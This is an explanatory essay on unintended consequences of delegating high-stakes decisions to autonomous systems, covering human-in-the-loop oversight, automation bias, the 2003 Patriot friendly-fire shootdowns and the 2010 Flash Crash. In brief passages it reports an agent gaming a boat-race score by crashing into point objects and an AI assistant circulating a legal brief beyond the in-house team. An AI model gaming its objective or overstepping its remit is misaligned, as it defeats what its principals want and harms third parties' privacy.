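# Unintended consequences of delegating high-stakes decisions to autonomous systems

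## What it means to delegate a decision to a machine

An AI agent is a language model that has a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser or access to an account, and chooses its own steps. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent would find a customer a better mobile phone contract. It would fetch a list of contracts from a price-comparison site, pick one, authorise the switch, cancel the old contract and arrange for the cancellation fee to leave the customer's bank account. The agent would make every choice after the customer's initial request.

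A delegated decision is one that a person or institution has the authority to make but lets a machine make, either outright or in effect. The definition includes authority because people can delegate only decisions that are theirs to make, and because whoever held the authority often remains answerable for the result. In November 2022 an Air Canada chatbot mistakenly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare. After a legal dispute between the customer and the airline, a tribunal ruled in February 2024 that the promise was binding. Armies, trading firms, welfare agencies and car companies also delegate decisions, and many did so long before language models existed. Most of these decisions go unnoticed, but a few lead to deaths or losses that no one in charge would have agreed to.

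An autonomous system selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. It may follow fixed rules or learn from data. Some writers use the term more narrowly. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) separates automated AI, whose behaviour comes from its designers' code, from autonomous AI, which also learns from its environment. It ranks autonomy in three ascending levels: achieving set objectives, adapting to change, and developing new objectives. The ranking helps describe how sophisticated a machine is, but it matters less to the person affected, since a fixed rule can stop a payment as firmly as a neural network can.

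The US military likewise defines autonomous weapons mainly by what the human operator does, and less by their technical sophistication, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which also reports that there is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the US definition, which covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Weapons that an operator can override also count. The definition may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered that the directive containing it be revised within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the revision will matter only if it changes this definition.

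A high-stakes setting is one in which a wrong decision can cause death, serious injury, ruin or irreversible damage. Weapons and cars are familiar examples, to which the philosopher Christine Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, adds life sentences passed by judges and denials of cover for life-saving treatment. She points out that a person often has no time to take back control of a weapon or a car, but usually does have time to intervene in a court or a hospital. The problems of high stakes and high speed can therefore occur separately.

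### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's part in a machine's decisions come from the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons by the level of human involvement. With a human in the loop, the weapon delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires under the supervision of an operator who can override it. With a human out of the loop, it selects targets and fires without human input. The same terms fit a bank's fraud filter. An analyst is in the loop if they must approve each account freeze, and on the loop if the filter freezes accounts and they can release them. If nobody reviews the freezes, humans are out of the loop.

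Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised one, and complains that writers swap such expressions until their practical meaning is unclear. The difference still matters. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that foresees a move from systems in which humans initiate actions to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor, in other words from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine says even complete autonomy may become necessary, citing the speed of future warfare. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's account of the document, also reports a Pentagon official's assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

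Such an assurance depends on what the human in the loop can do. Suppose an official must sign 600 machine-prepared decisions in an eight-hour day. That leaves 48 seconds for each, which is too little time to open a file, telephone anyone or look at evidence the machine did not supply. The official formally approves every decision but has no influence on the outcome, because the same 600 letters would have gone out without the official. A US Army lawyer quoted by Human Rights Watch made the same point about weapons, warning that oversight fails if the operator is "merely a rubber stamp". The organisation therefore counts a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision of it is too limited to matter.

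Speed can likewise leave a supervisor without real control. Engineers call a system tightly coupled when its parts are linked so directly that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. The supervisor of such a system may have a stop button but be unable to press it in time.

Even an approver with plenty of time can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. Susienka cites research in which practitioners relied heavily on AI recommendations even though they knew in general terms about the technology's limits. She also describes COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its makers did not intend courts to rely on it alone, but she writes that courts frequently do.

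Human approval can still be a meaningful check. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that child-welfare call screeners were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's consent. The test of any approver is whether they would have stopped a bad output. An approver who has never refused anything is a warning sign, though it could also mean that the machine was right every time.

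### When an outcome counts as unintended

An outcome is unintended if no one with authority over the decision would have approved it, had they seen the facts available at the time. In another example from Gabriel and colleagues, a lawyer tells an AI assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback, and the assistant breaches privacy by sending it beyond the in-house team. The assistant did roughly what it was told, but the outcome was unintended because the lawyer would have stopped the message if shown the list of recipients beforehand.

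The phrase "facts available at the time" excludes hindsight, so a decision does not become unintended merely because things went wrong later. It also covers facts that somebody had, or could easily have found, even if they never reached the machine. For example, the lawyer's assistant may have had no information about who was in-house, but the firm did.

Several kinds of harm do not meet this test. For example, a fraudster who has an AI agent write phishing emails gets the result he wanted. His victims' objections do not make that result unintended, because they had no authority over the decision.

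Harm that the people in charge foresaw and accepted is a harder case because it often looks like error from outside. Susienka imagines a bank that uses a credit model to keep out risky borrowers, even if that means refusing some safe ones. By the standard of accuracy, a safe borrower who is refused has been wronged. But the bank chose to accept such refusals, and a manager looking at the same file would refuse him again, unable to tell him from the risky borrowers who resemble him.

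Some bad outcomes follow from reasonable gambles. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess devised a score for prisoners seeking parole in Illinois, based on 21 factors such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that of 68 men with at least 16 factors in their favour, one committed another crime. A parole board with that man's file would have released him, and the decision would have been right even though he reoffended.

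The same software fault can cause unintended errors at first and accepted harm later. Suppose an agency expects one in a hundred of its automatic letters to be wrong. It has accepted that error rate, but each wrong letter is still unintended, because an official who compared it with the correct records would not send it. If senior officials then learn that the letters are wrong for a whole class of people and let them go out anyway, the agency has accepted the harm from the later letters.

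Military policy contains a similar idea. The Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons Autonomy* quotes the 2012 US directive, which aimed to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The directive lists malfunction as only one of many causes, along with human error, coding mistakes, lost communications and enemy cyber attack. The weakness of any such test is that it depends on what people would have done, and after a disaster everybody has a motive to say they would have refused. What they wrote beforehand and what they did when they found out are better evidence.

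### Why people delegate

Institutions sometimes delegate a decision because no person could do the job. The Department of Defense's older directive on autonomous weapons allowed human-supervised systems to defend crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", though not to select humans as targets. A time-critical attack arrives too fast for a person to respond, and a saturation attack brings too many objects at once. Speed and volume cause the same problems in civilian life, in markets where prices move within milliseconds and in agencies with millions of files. Cost and safety are also motives. Even Human Rights Watch, which wants fully autonomous weapons banned, grants that militaries value them because they need fewer people and put fewer soldiers at risk.

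Another reason to delegate a decision is consistency, since a formula always gives the same answer for the same data. Burgess hoped that his score would make parole less political. But consistency does not guarantee fairness. Susienka notes that COMPAS more often wrongly marked black defendants as likely to reoffend, and more often wrongly marked white defendants as unlikely to. The program's owner largely rejects this criticism.

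The best-supported argument for delegating is that formulas make fewer mistakes. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour that compared specialists' judgement with statistical or other mechanical rules. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, while the specialists did substantially better in 6–16%. The rules also outperformed experienced specialists. Specialists did relatively worse when the data included clinical interviews, which counts against the idea that meeting the person gives the expert an edge.

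The rules can be simple. Burgess gave each of his 21 factors a 0 or a 1 and added them up. The score's predictions that a man was unlikely to break parole were right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Its predictions that a man was likely to break parole were right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The score did modestly better, but only the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

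Recht explains why this keeps happening. Put everyone whose recorded data are identical into one group. A rule has to give them all the same forecast, *p*. If a share *q* of the group goes on to reoffend, the group's average penalty is

*q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0)

where *S*(*p*, 1) is the penalty for forecasting *p* when a person does reoffend and *S*(*p*, 0) the penalty when he does not. Once the penalties are fixed, the best forecast depends on *q* and on nothing else about the people in the group. Say that 80% of them reoffend and the penalty is the squared distance between forecast and result. A forecast of 0.8 for everyone costs 0.16 on average, while declaring everyone certain to reoffend costs 0.20 and a shrug of 0.5 costs 0.25.

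The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1942 that no individual has an 80% chance of anything. A given delinquent, he argued, will certainly reoffend or certainly go straight, for reasons in his own life. Allport may have been right, but a forecaster still cannot tell from the data which delinquents will reoffend. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill added that if every patient really were unique, a doctor's past experience would be as useless as the statistician's table.

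The result is solid only when the question has a short list of possible answers, a machine can read the data, the future resembles the past, and performance is judged on average. Rules also become outdated. Recht cites evidence that medical risk assessments may stay unchanged for decades although they stop working within years. The findings strongly support letting a formula forecast parole violations, but only weakly support letting it run anything open-ended. Even where the machine is right, Susienka would object that a person facing a life sentence deserves a human being who takes responsibility for it.

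### How a better average can hide a worse mistake

Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 book set off the modern debate, also supplied the best-known counterexample to his own thesis. Suppose a table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on any Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anybody who knows about the leg will put the chance near zero, while a table with no entry for broken legs will still give 90%. Meehl's answer was to count how often specialists are right when they claim to have spotted an exception, because a specialist who claims too many will do worse than the table. That is a fair reply about accuracy over a year of Fridays, but it doesn't correct the table's absurd answer for this one.

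In an invented example, people get 500 of 10,000 cases wrong and a machine gets 300 wrong. Ten of the machine's errors are broken-leg errors, which no person would have made, and each does a hundred times the damage of an ordinary mistake. If an ordinary mistake does one unit of damage, the people have done 500 units and the machine has done 1,290 (290 from its ordinary mistakes and 1,000 from the other ten), even though the machine is more accurate. One could write the heavier penalty into *S*, but someone would have to think of the error first, and the past data would need to contain enough examples to learn from.

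Language models may be especially prone to odd errors. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) observe that human mistakes cluster at the edges of what a person knows, increase with fatigue and often come with an admission of ignorance. They argue that language models' mistakes are scattered across subjects and stated as confidently as correct answers. Hospitals count surgical instruments after an operation because people are known to leave them behind, but nobody has a comparable routine for mistakes that people don't make. The essay gives examples but no measurements, and it describes the models of early 2025. Schneier and Sanders also concede that people share some of these oddities, since the wording of a poll question sways them too. But their claim is about the kind of error, so a falling error rate does not by itself refute it.

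A machine can also produce odd results while working exactly as built. Designers usually have to give a system a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what people actually want. Gabriel and colleagues describe an AI agent trained on a boat-racing game, where the aim was to finish the race but the proxy was the score. The agent learned to score more by repeatedly crashing into objects that awarded points.

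## Patriot air defence in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system. A battery has a radar, a computer, missile launchers and a small crew who watch symbols on a screen. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries intercepted Iraqi missiles, but they also shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen in total. Both aircraft were flying home from their missions, and no commander who knew what they were would have approved firing on them.

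John Hawley, an Army psychologist, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's efforts to improve its operators' vigilance after the two shootdowns. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps to track and classify targets, but the operator is "in the loop" and must decide whether to fire. In automatic mode, the operator is only "on the loop", and the system fires unless someone stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

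The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s American system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in air full of friendly aircraft, where a computer is more likely to misidentify what it detects. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it therefore told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to work through each step of an engagement. Hawley warned colleagues in 1992 that relying on the automatic mode would lead to trouble. The Army kept using it and cut its crews' training and experience.

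### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, RAF Tornado ZG710 was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the fullest official account of what happened next. It summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

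A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado. The computer compared the track with its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so would be heading for the battery. The criteria were very broad and drew on many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's flight profile met them as it began to descend. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

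Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have corrected the mistake. A ground station sends a radio signal, and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The battery sent an encrypted signal, Mode 4, and received no reply. The Board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the equipment before take-off and the navigator had checked the switches, but the Board found no firm evidence that the IFF had answered any signal during the mission. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, which nobody had loaded into the battery's equipment. The Board held that the missing code made the accident more likely, though a power failure might also have stopped the Tornado from replying in Mode 1.

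The crew therefore saw the symbol of an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no wider picture of the aircraft around them. They could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had spent little time on the threats from Iraq or on recognising false alarms. They fired, and their missile killed both men in the Tornado instantly. The Board believed that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

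The crew had followed the rules of engagement. The American inquiry found no negligence and blamed the misidentification on the failed IFF, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British Board identified eight contributory factors, including the Tornado's IFF, the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the planning of air routes. The British finding is more useful for preventing another accident. A repaired IFF would have saved this Tornado, but the battery would still have treated a descending aircraft as a missile the next time an IFF failed. Such failures were common. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that IFF Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many pre-war exercises.

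### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby, so that no missile could be fired until someone made a launcher ready again.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer overseeing the engagement from battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order had the same effect as an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The director had either never known the order would have this effect or forgotten it under pressure. The interceptor was a newer type that uses its own seeker to find its target in the last part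 of its flight. In Hawley's reconstruction, the seeker found no ballistic missile and picked up an F/A-18 that happened to be there.

The pilot was Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. UPI (2003) quotes a message in which he had described the air lanes that kept aircraft from colliding and routed them away from the Army's Patriot batteries.

As a precaution, commanders had required a person's order before any missile could launch. This check failed because the person who gave the order did not realise that it approved a launch.

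*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that a military investigation had traced the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board also recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls that hindsight bias and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The board may have been right that somebody could have stopped the missile, but the Army had taught its crews to trust the system, and it is hard to see why they would have doubted it in the few moments they had.

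### Why approval became close to a formality

Human approval of a machine's decision is a useful check only if the person has a reason to refuse that the machine has not already considered. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost none. Their screen showed the computer's own conclusion. They in effect counted the same evidence twice when they treated the missing IFF reply as separate confirmation, because the computer already used a missing reply as one of its signs of a hostile missile.

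Some of the contrary evidence was outside the battery. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* reports that no Iraqi aircraft were flying at that stage of the war. Anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, so a real one was improbable. Like Professor Glotz's broken leg, the absence of Iraqi aircraft was a relevant fact that the system did not take into account. A crew with a good link to headquarters and some training in Iraqi threats might have considered it. Without either, a crew with a minute to decide had little except the symbol to judge by.

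How far to trust that symbol depended on how many real missiles there were. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If the computer recognised every real missile and mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, those flights would produce 41 false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and the symbol would be right only 18% of the time (9 out of 50). With 900 real missiles and the same error rate, it would be right 96% of the time (900 out of 941). The Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation, and the training to trust it, were suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to the 2003 war.

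The error rate in that example is invented, and the real one is not public. The loss of two aircraft in 41,000 flights suggests a far lower rate, but it reflects only the errors that nobody caught. According to a US Army report quoted by CBS News, Patriots at various places in the theatre were showing ballistic missiles that did not exist. The computers usually corrected these mistakes, but a crew that fired at once, as its training encouraged, gave the computer less time to do so.

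The US military confirmed to CBS that Patriots carrying simulated missiles had already had problems with friendly fire in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one case, a battery would have destroyed all four F-16s in a formation. The night after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 over Iraq, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and disabled it with a missile. Patriots continued to operate after that incident, and White died about nine days later.

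Crews also fail to stay alert for the rare moments when they need to act. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. His evidence comes mainly from long experience with a single weapon, though experiments on automation bias support the same conclusion.

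### The danger of firing too late

In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the engagements as successes, because enough other sensors had observed them, and the ninth as a probable success. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that the batteries held fire on six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land.

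Patriot's 2003 record calls for some caution. The system had also looked like a triumph in the 1991 war, until Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation, found good evidence for only two to four interceptions out of 44. The 2003 count rests on better observation. But Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, quoted in *Patriots hold your applause* (2003), pointed out that the Iraqi missiles were slower and easier to hit than the Scuds of 1991, and that Patriot could not cope with low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board accepted that the targets were relatively slow, but replied that they were still fairly demanding because of their short range and the wish to destroy them at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads.

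A simple calculation shows why an army might teach its crews to fire early. Let *p* be the chance that a track is a real missile, *M* the number of people who will die if the crew holds fire and it is real, and *F* the number who will die if the crew fires and it is a friendly aircraft. Firing costs fewer lives on average when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

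If a missile would kill ten people at the battery and a friendly aircraft carries two, the crew should fire whenever the chance that a track is a missile is above one in six, even though most tracks at that threshold would be friendly. The threshold would be lower still for a chemical warhead heading for a crowded base.

But the formula assumes that the crew must fire immediately or not at all, whereas the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Waiting could bring better information, up to the last moment at which an interceptor could still stop a real missile. The British Board thought that a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, but its published summary gives no figure for how long the crew could safely have waited.

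Rules for holding fire can also be too strict. Philip Coyle, who had overseen the Pentagon's weapons tests, told the Los Angeles Times in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that a system unable to tell a missile from an aeroplane needed much more restrictive rules of engagement. After White's death the Air Force went further and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley observes that a ballistic missile often arrives before authorisation can be given, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. The order did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Missing a threat can be deadly. Euronews' *Iranian drone that killed US soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defences* (2026) reports an Army inquiry into a drone that got past American defences and killed six soldiers.

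The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley agrees that the Army made improvements, and crews now learn that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But he wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the test script. He also accepts that a large salvo of missiles would overwhelm any crew that insisted on deciding each shot, so he advises using automation where the threat requires it and training people for much longer.

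### Two cases from the Cold War

More human control would not have helped aboard the USS *Vincennes*. On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a survey of automation in air defence, examines the case alongside the Patriot shootdowns. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might, and the captain acted on their reports. The crew misread correct data while under attack, and a machine that checked the altitude itself could have contradicted them. Better displays might also have helped, since the crew had to compare successive altitude figures to see whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. People can also misidentify aircraft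 without a missile battery's computer. When three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait in March 2026, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* later reported that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have fired the missiles.

In 1983, a Soviet officer caught a warning system's mistake. Just after midnight on 26 September, a satellite system called Oko reported an American missile launch, and it eventually reported five missiles. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, the country was on alert for retaliation because the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the warning was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely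 to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He was right, as sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning. As with Patriot's misclassification of the Tornado, the error was in the system, but Petrov had a reason for doubt that came from outside it, and his job was to report an attack, not to fire. His success is weak evidence that a person will catch such errors. By his own account he was not certain, and if the missiles had been real, the same reasoning would have used up some of the few minutes Soviet leaders had to respond.

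## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Unlike the Patriot shootdowns, which each involved one weapon system, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 involved many trading programs owned by different firms, and most of the programs did what their owners had set them to do. That afternoon the main American share indices, already down more than 4% on the day, fell another 5–6% within minutes, recovered almost as quickly, and closed about 3% down.

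The official account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. It traces the start of the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because the seller gains when the index falls. E-minis trade only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers.

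### From 2.32 to 2.45 p.m.

Fears about Greek government debt had unsettled markets all day. By 2.30 p.m. in New York, the value of standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2.32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reprints the regulators' summary and a New York Times article, names the company as Waddell & Reed.

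The company used a program set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. It sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. For an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

The early buyers probably included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and rarely hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2.41 and 2.44. The price of the E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes. Arbitrageurs, who make money from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap E-minis and at the same time sold shares, or funds that track the same index, which spread the fall to the stock market.

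With few other buyers left, the high-frequency programs began to trade with one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. The price dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds, and standing offers to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

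At 28 seconds past 2.45, the exchange's computer halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that this kind of halt guards against chains of stop orders. Many traders leave these orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down to the level of the next order. The computer pauses the market when such a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders but cannot trade, and an auction then sets the reopening price.

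The market reopened with buyers offering 1,056.50 and rose to 1,097 over the next three minutes, according to testimony by CME Group, which owns the exchange. The regulators found that selling pressure eased during the pause and interest in buying grew. The pause probably contributed to the recovery, because the fall was speeding up until the second it began, although prices had already fallen so far that bargain hunters might have arrived anyway.

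### How selling sped up the selling

A selling rule based on volume fails when the volume consists of traders reselling the same contracts to one another. The rule seems cautious because high volume suggests that there are many buyers, and that a large seller can therefore sell more without disturbing the price.

In a hypothetical market, traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute besides those a program sells, and the program sells 9% of the previous minute's total volume. Each contract it sells adds one to the volume if the buyer keeps it, but ten if fast traders resell it until it has changed hands ten times within the minute.

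| Minute | Program sells (one change of hands) | Total volume | Program sells (ten changes of hands) | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 10,900 | 900 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 981 | 10,981 | 1,710 | 27,100 |
| 3 | 988 | 10,988 | 2,439 | 34,390 |
| 4 | 989 | 10,989 | 3,095 | 40,951 |

By the fourth minute the program sells three times as fast in the busier market, although nobody new wants to buy. If *S* is the number of contracts the program sells in one minute and *m* the number of times each of them changes hands, the number it sells in the next minute is

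0.09 × (10,000 + *m* × *S*)

Sales level off at about 989 a minute when *m* is 1 and at 9,000 when *m* is 10. If *m* exceeds about 11 (1 divided by 0.09), the program sells faster and faster until it has nothing left to sell.

The real market was more complicated, and nobody has published a value of *m* for that afternoon. But during the hot-potato seconds, high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings, so volume was a very poor guide to demand. Kyle concludes in the slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the surge in volume made the program sell faster and probably increased its temporary effect on the price.

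A price limit would have broken the loop. For example, the company could have set the program to stop selling if the E-mini fell 2% below its starting price. The company would then have been only partly insured in a falling market, when it most wanted the insurance. That was a reason to leave the limit out, but a weak one for a sale this large on such a volatile day.

### Shares for a penny

Many individual shares were still falling while the E-mini recovered. Market makers are firms that offer both to buy and to sell a share and earn the difference between the two prices. Many of their programs had stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation before trading resumed.

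The staff had good reasons to hesitate. They told regulators they had wondered whether the prices were bad data, and whether exchanges would later cancel some trades, leaving them with half of a transaction. Because so many prices were falling together, some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Several firms went back to manual trading, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and their staff could follow only some of the shares. Others offered worse prices or bought less, and a significant number withdrew altogether.

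The automatic stops had handed control back to people, as their designers intended, and cautious people then chose not to buy. Meanwhile, falling prices triggered stop orders that small investors had left with their brokers. These became orders to sell at any available price, and for some shares the only remaining quotes were stub quotes, which are prices so far from the market that nobody expects a trade at them. Market makers posted them because the rules required them to quote prices at all times, even when they did not want to trade. As a result, some investors sold shares for a penny or less, and some buyers paid as much as $100,000 for a share.

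Between 2.40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2.40 levels. These trades were a small part of the market, since over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2.40 price. The exchanges agreed that evening to cancel all the trades that met the 60% threshold, which did not help investors who had sold at half price.

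Everyone involved had a defensible rule. The fund wanted insurance, the high-frequency firms limited their holdings, the market makers stopped trading on prices they did not trust, and the small investors wanted to cap their losses. Some people who bought near the bottom did well, but an investor who had seen the 2.40 price beside an offer of one cent would have refused to sell, so the sale was unintended even though no program had malfunctioned. The markets were also tightly coupled. The steepest part of the E-mini's fall lasted four and a half minutes, which left little time to find out what other firms' programs were doing.

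### The dispute over the cause

The exchange objected to the official account the day after its release. CME Group (2010) argued that the fund's sale was a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. The fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. Waddell & Reed defended itself similarly in a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, saying that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily.

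The 1.3% understates the sale's importance because it compares the sale with a total that counts a contract every time it changes hands. A better comparison is with the number of contracts that investors wanted to keep. According to the regulators, among investors who were building up lasting positions from 2.32 to 2.45, sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts on balance and buyers bought only about 50,000. The fund sold about 35,000 of those 80,000. Without it, the other sellers would have sold about 45,000, fewer than the buyers took. The sale was therefore large enough to account for the excess of selling over buying. This does not prove that there would have been no crash without it, since some of the buyers may have come only because the price had dropped.

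The program's 5% share of volume may follow from its own rule, which was to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume. If volume doubled from one minute to the next, the program's share of the current minute would drop to 4.5%. Its share could therefore fall even while it was selling faster.

Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program only ever named a price and waited for buyers. Selling this way does not push the price down. But a study by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that half of the fund's orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available. A market order to sell uses up the offer it accepts and pushes the price down.

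Kirilenko and colleagues studied the high-frequency traders using records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, from more than 15,000 accounts. They classed 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders and measured, second by second, how their holdings moved with the price. This relationship did not change significantly as the price collapsed. Together, the 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

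This weakens the popular idea that high-frequency programs went wrong that afternoon. They behaved much as they had on the quiet days before, including selling again soon after buying, and this helped push the price down once a very large seller appeared. Slower market makers did change their behaviour. The study is not fully independent of the official account, because its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors and the regulators had used an early version of their analysis. It also covers only completed trades, which matters for the last suspect.

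That suspect is Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' home near Heathrow Airport. His offence was spoofing, which his lawyers at Dechert (2020) describe as placing orders to affect prices rather than to trade. The exchange shows everyone the orders waiting within ten price steps of the last trade, but not who placed them. A program that treats many sell orders as a sign of falling prices therefore cannot tell whether their owner means to sell. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reports that Sarao admitted one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He had already spent four months in a London jail. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention, after prosecutors had asked for no more prison time because he had helped them find other cheats.

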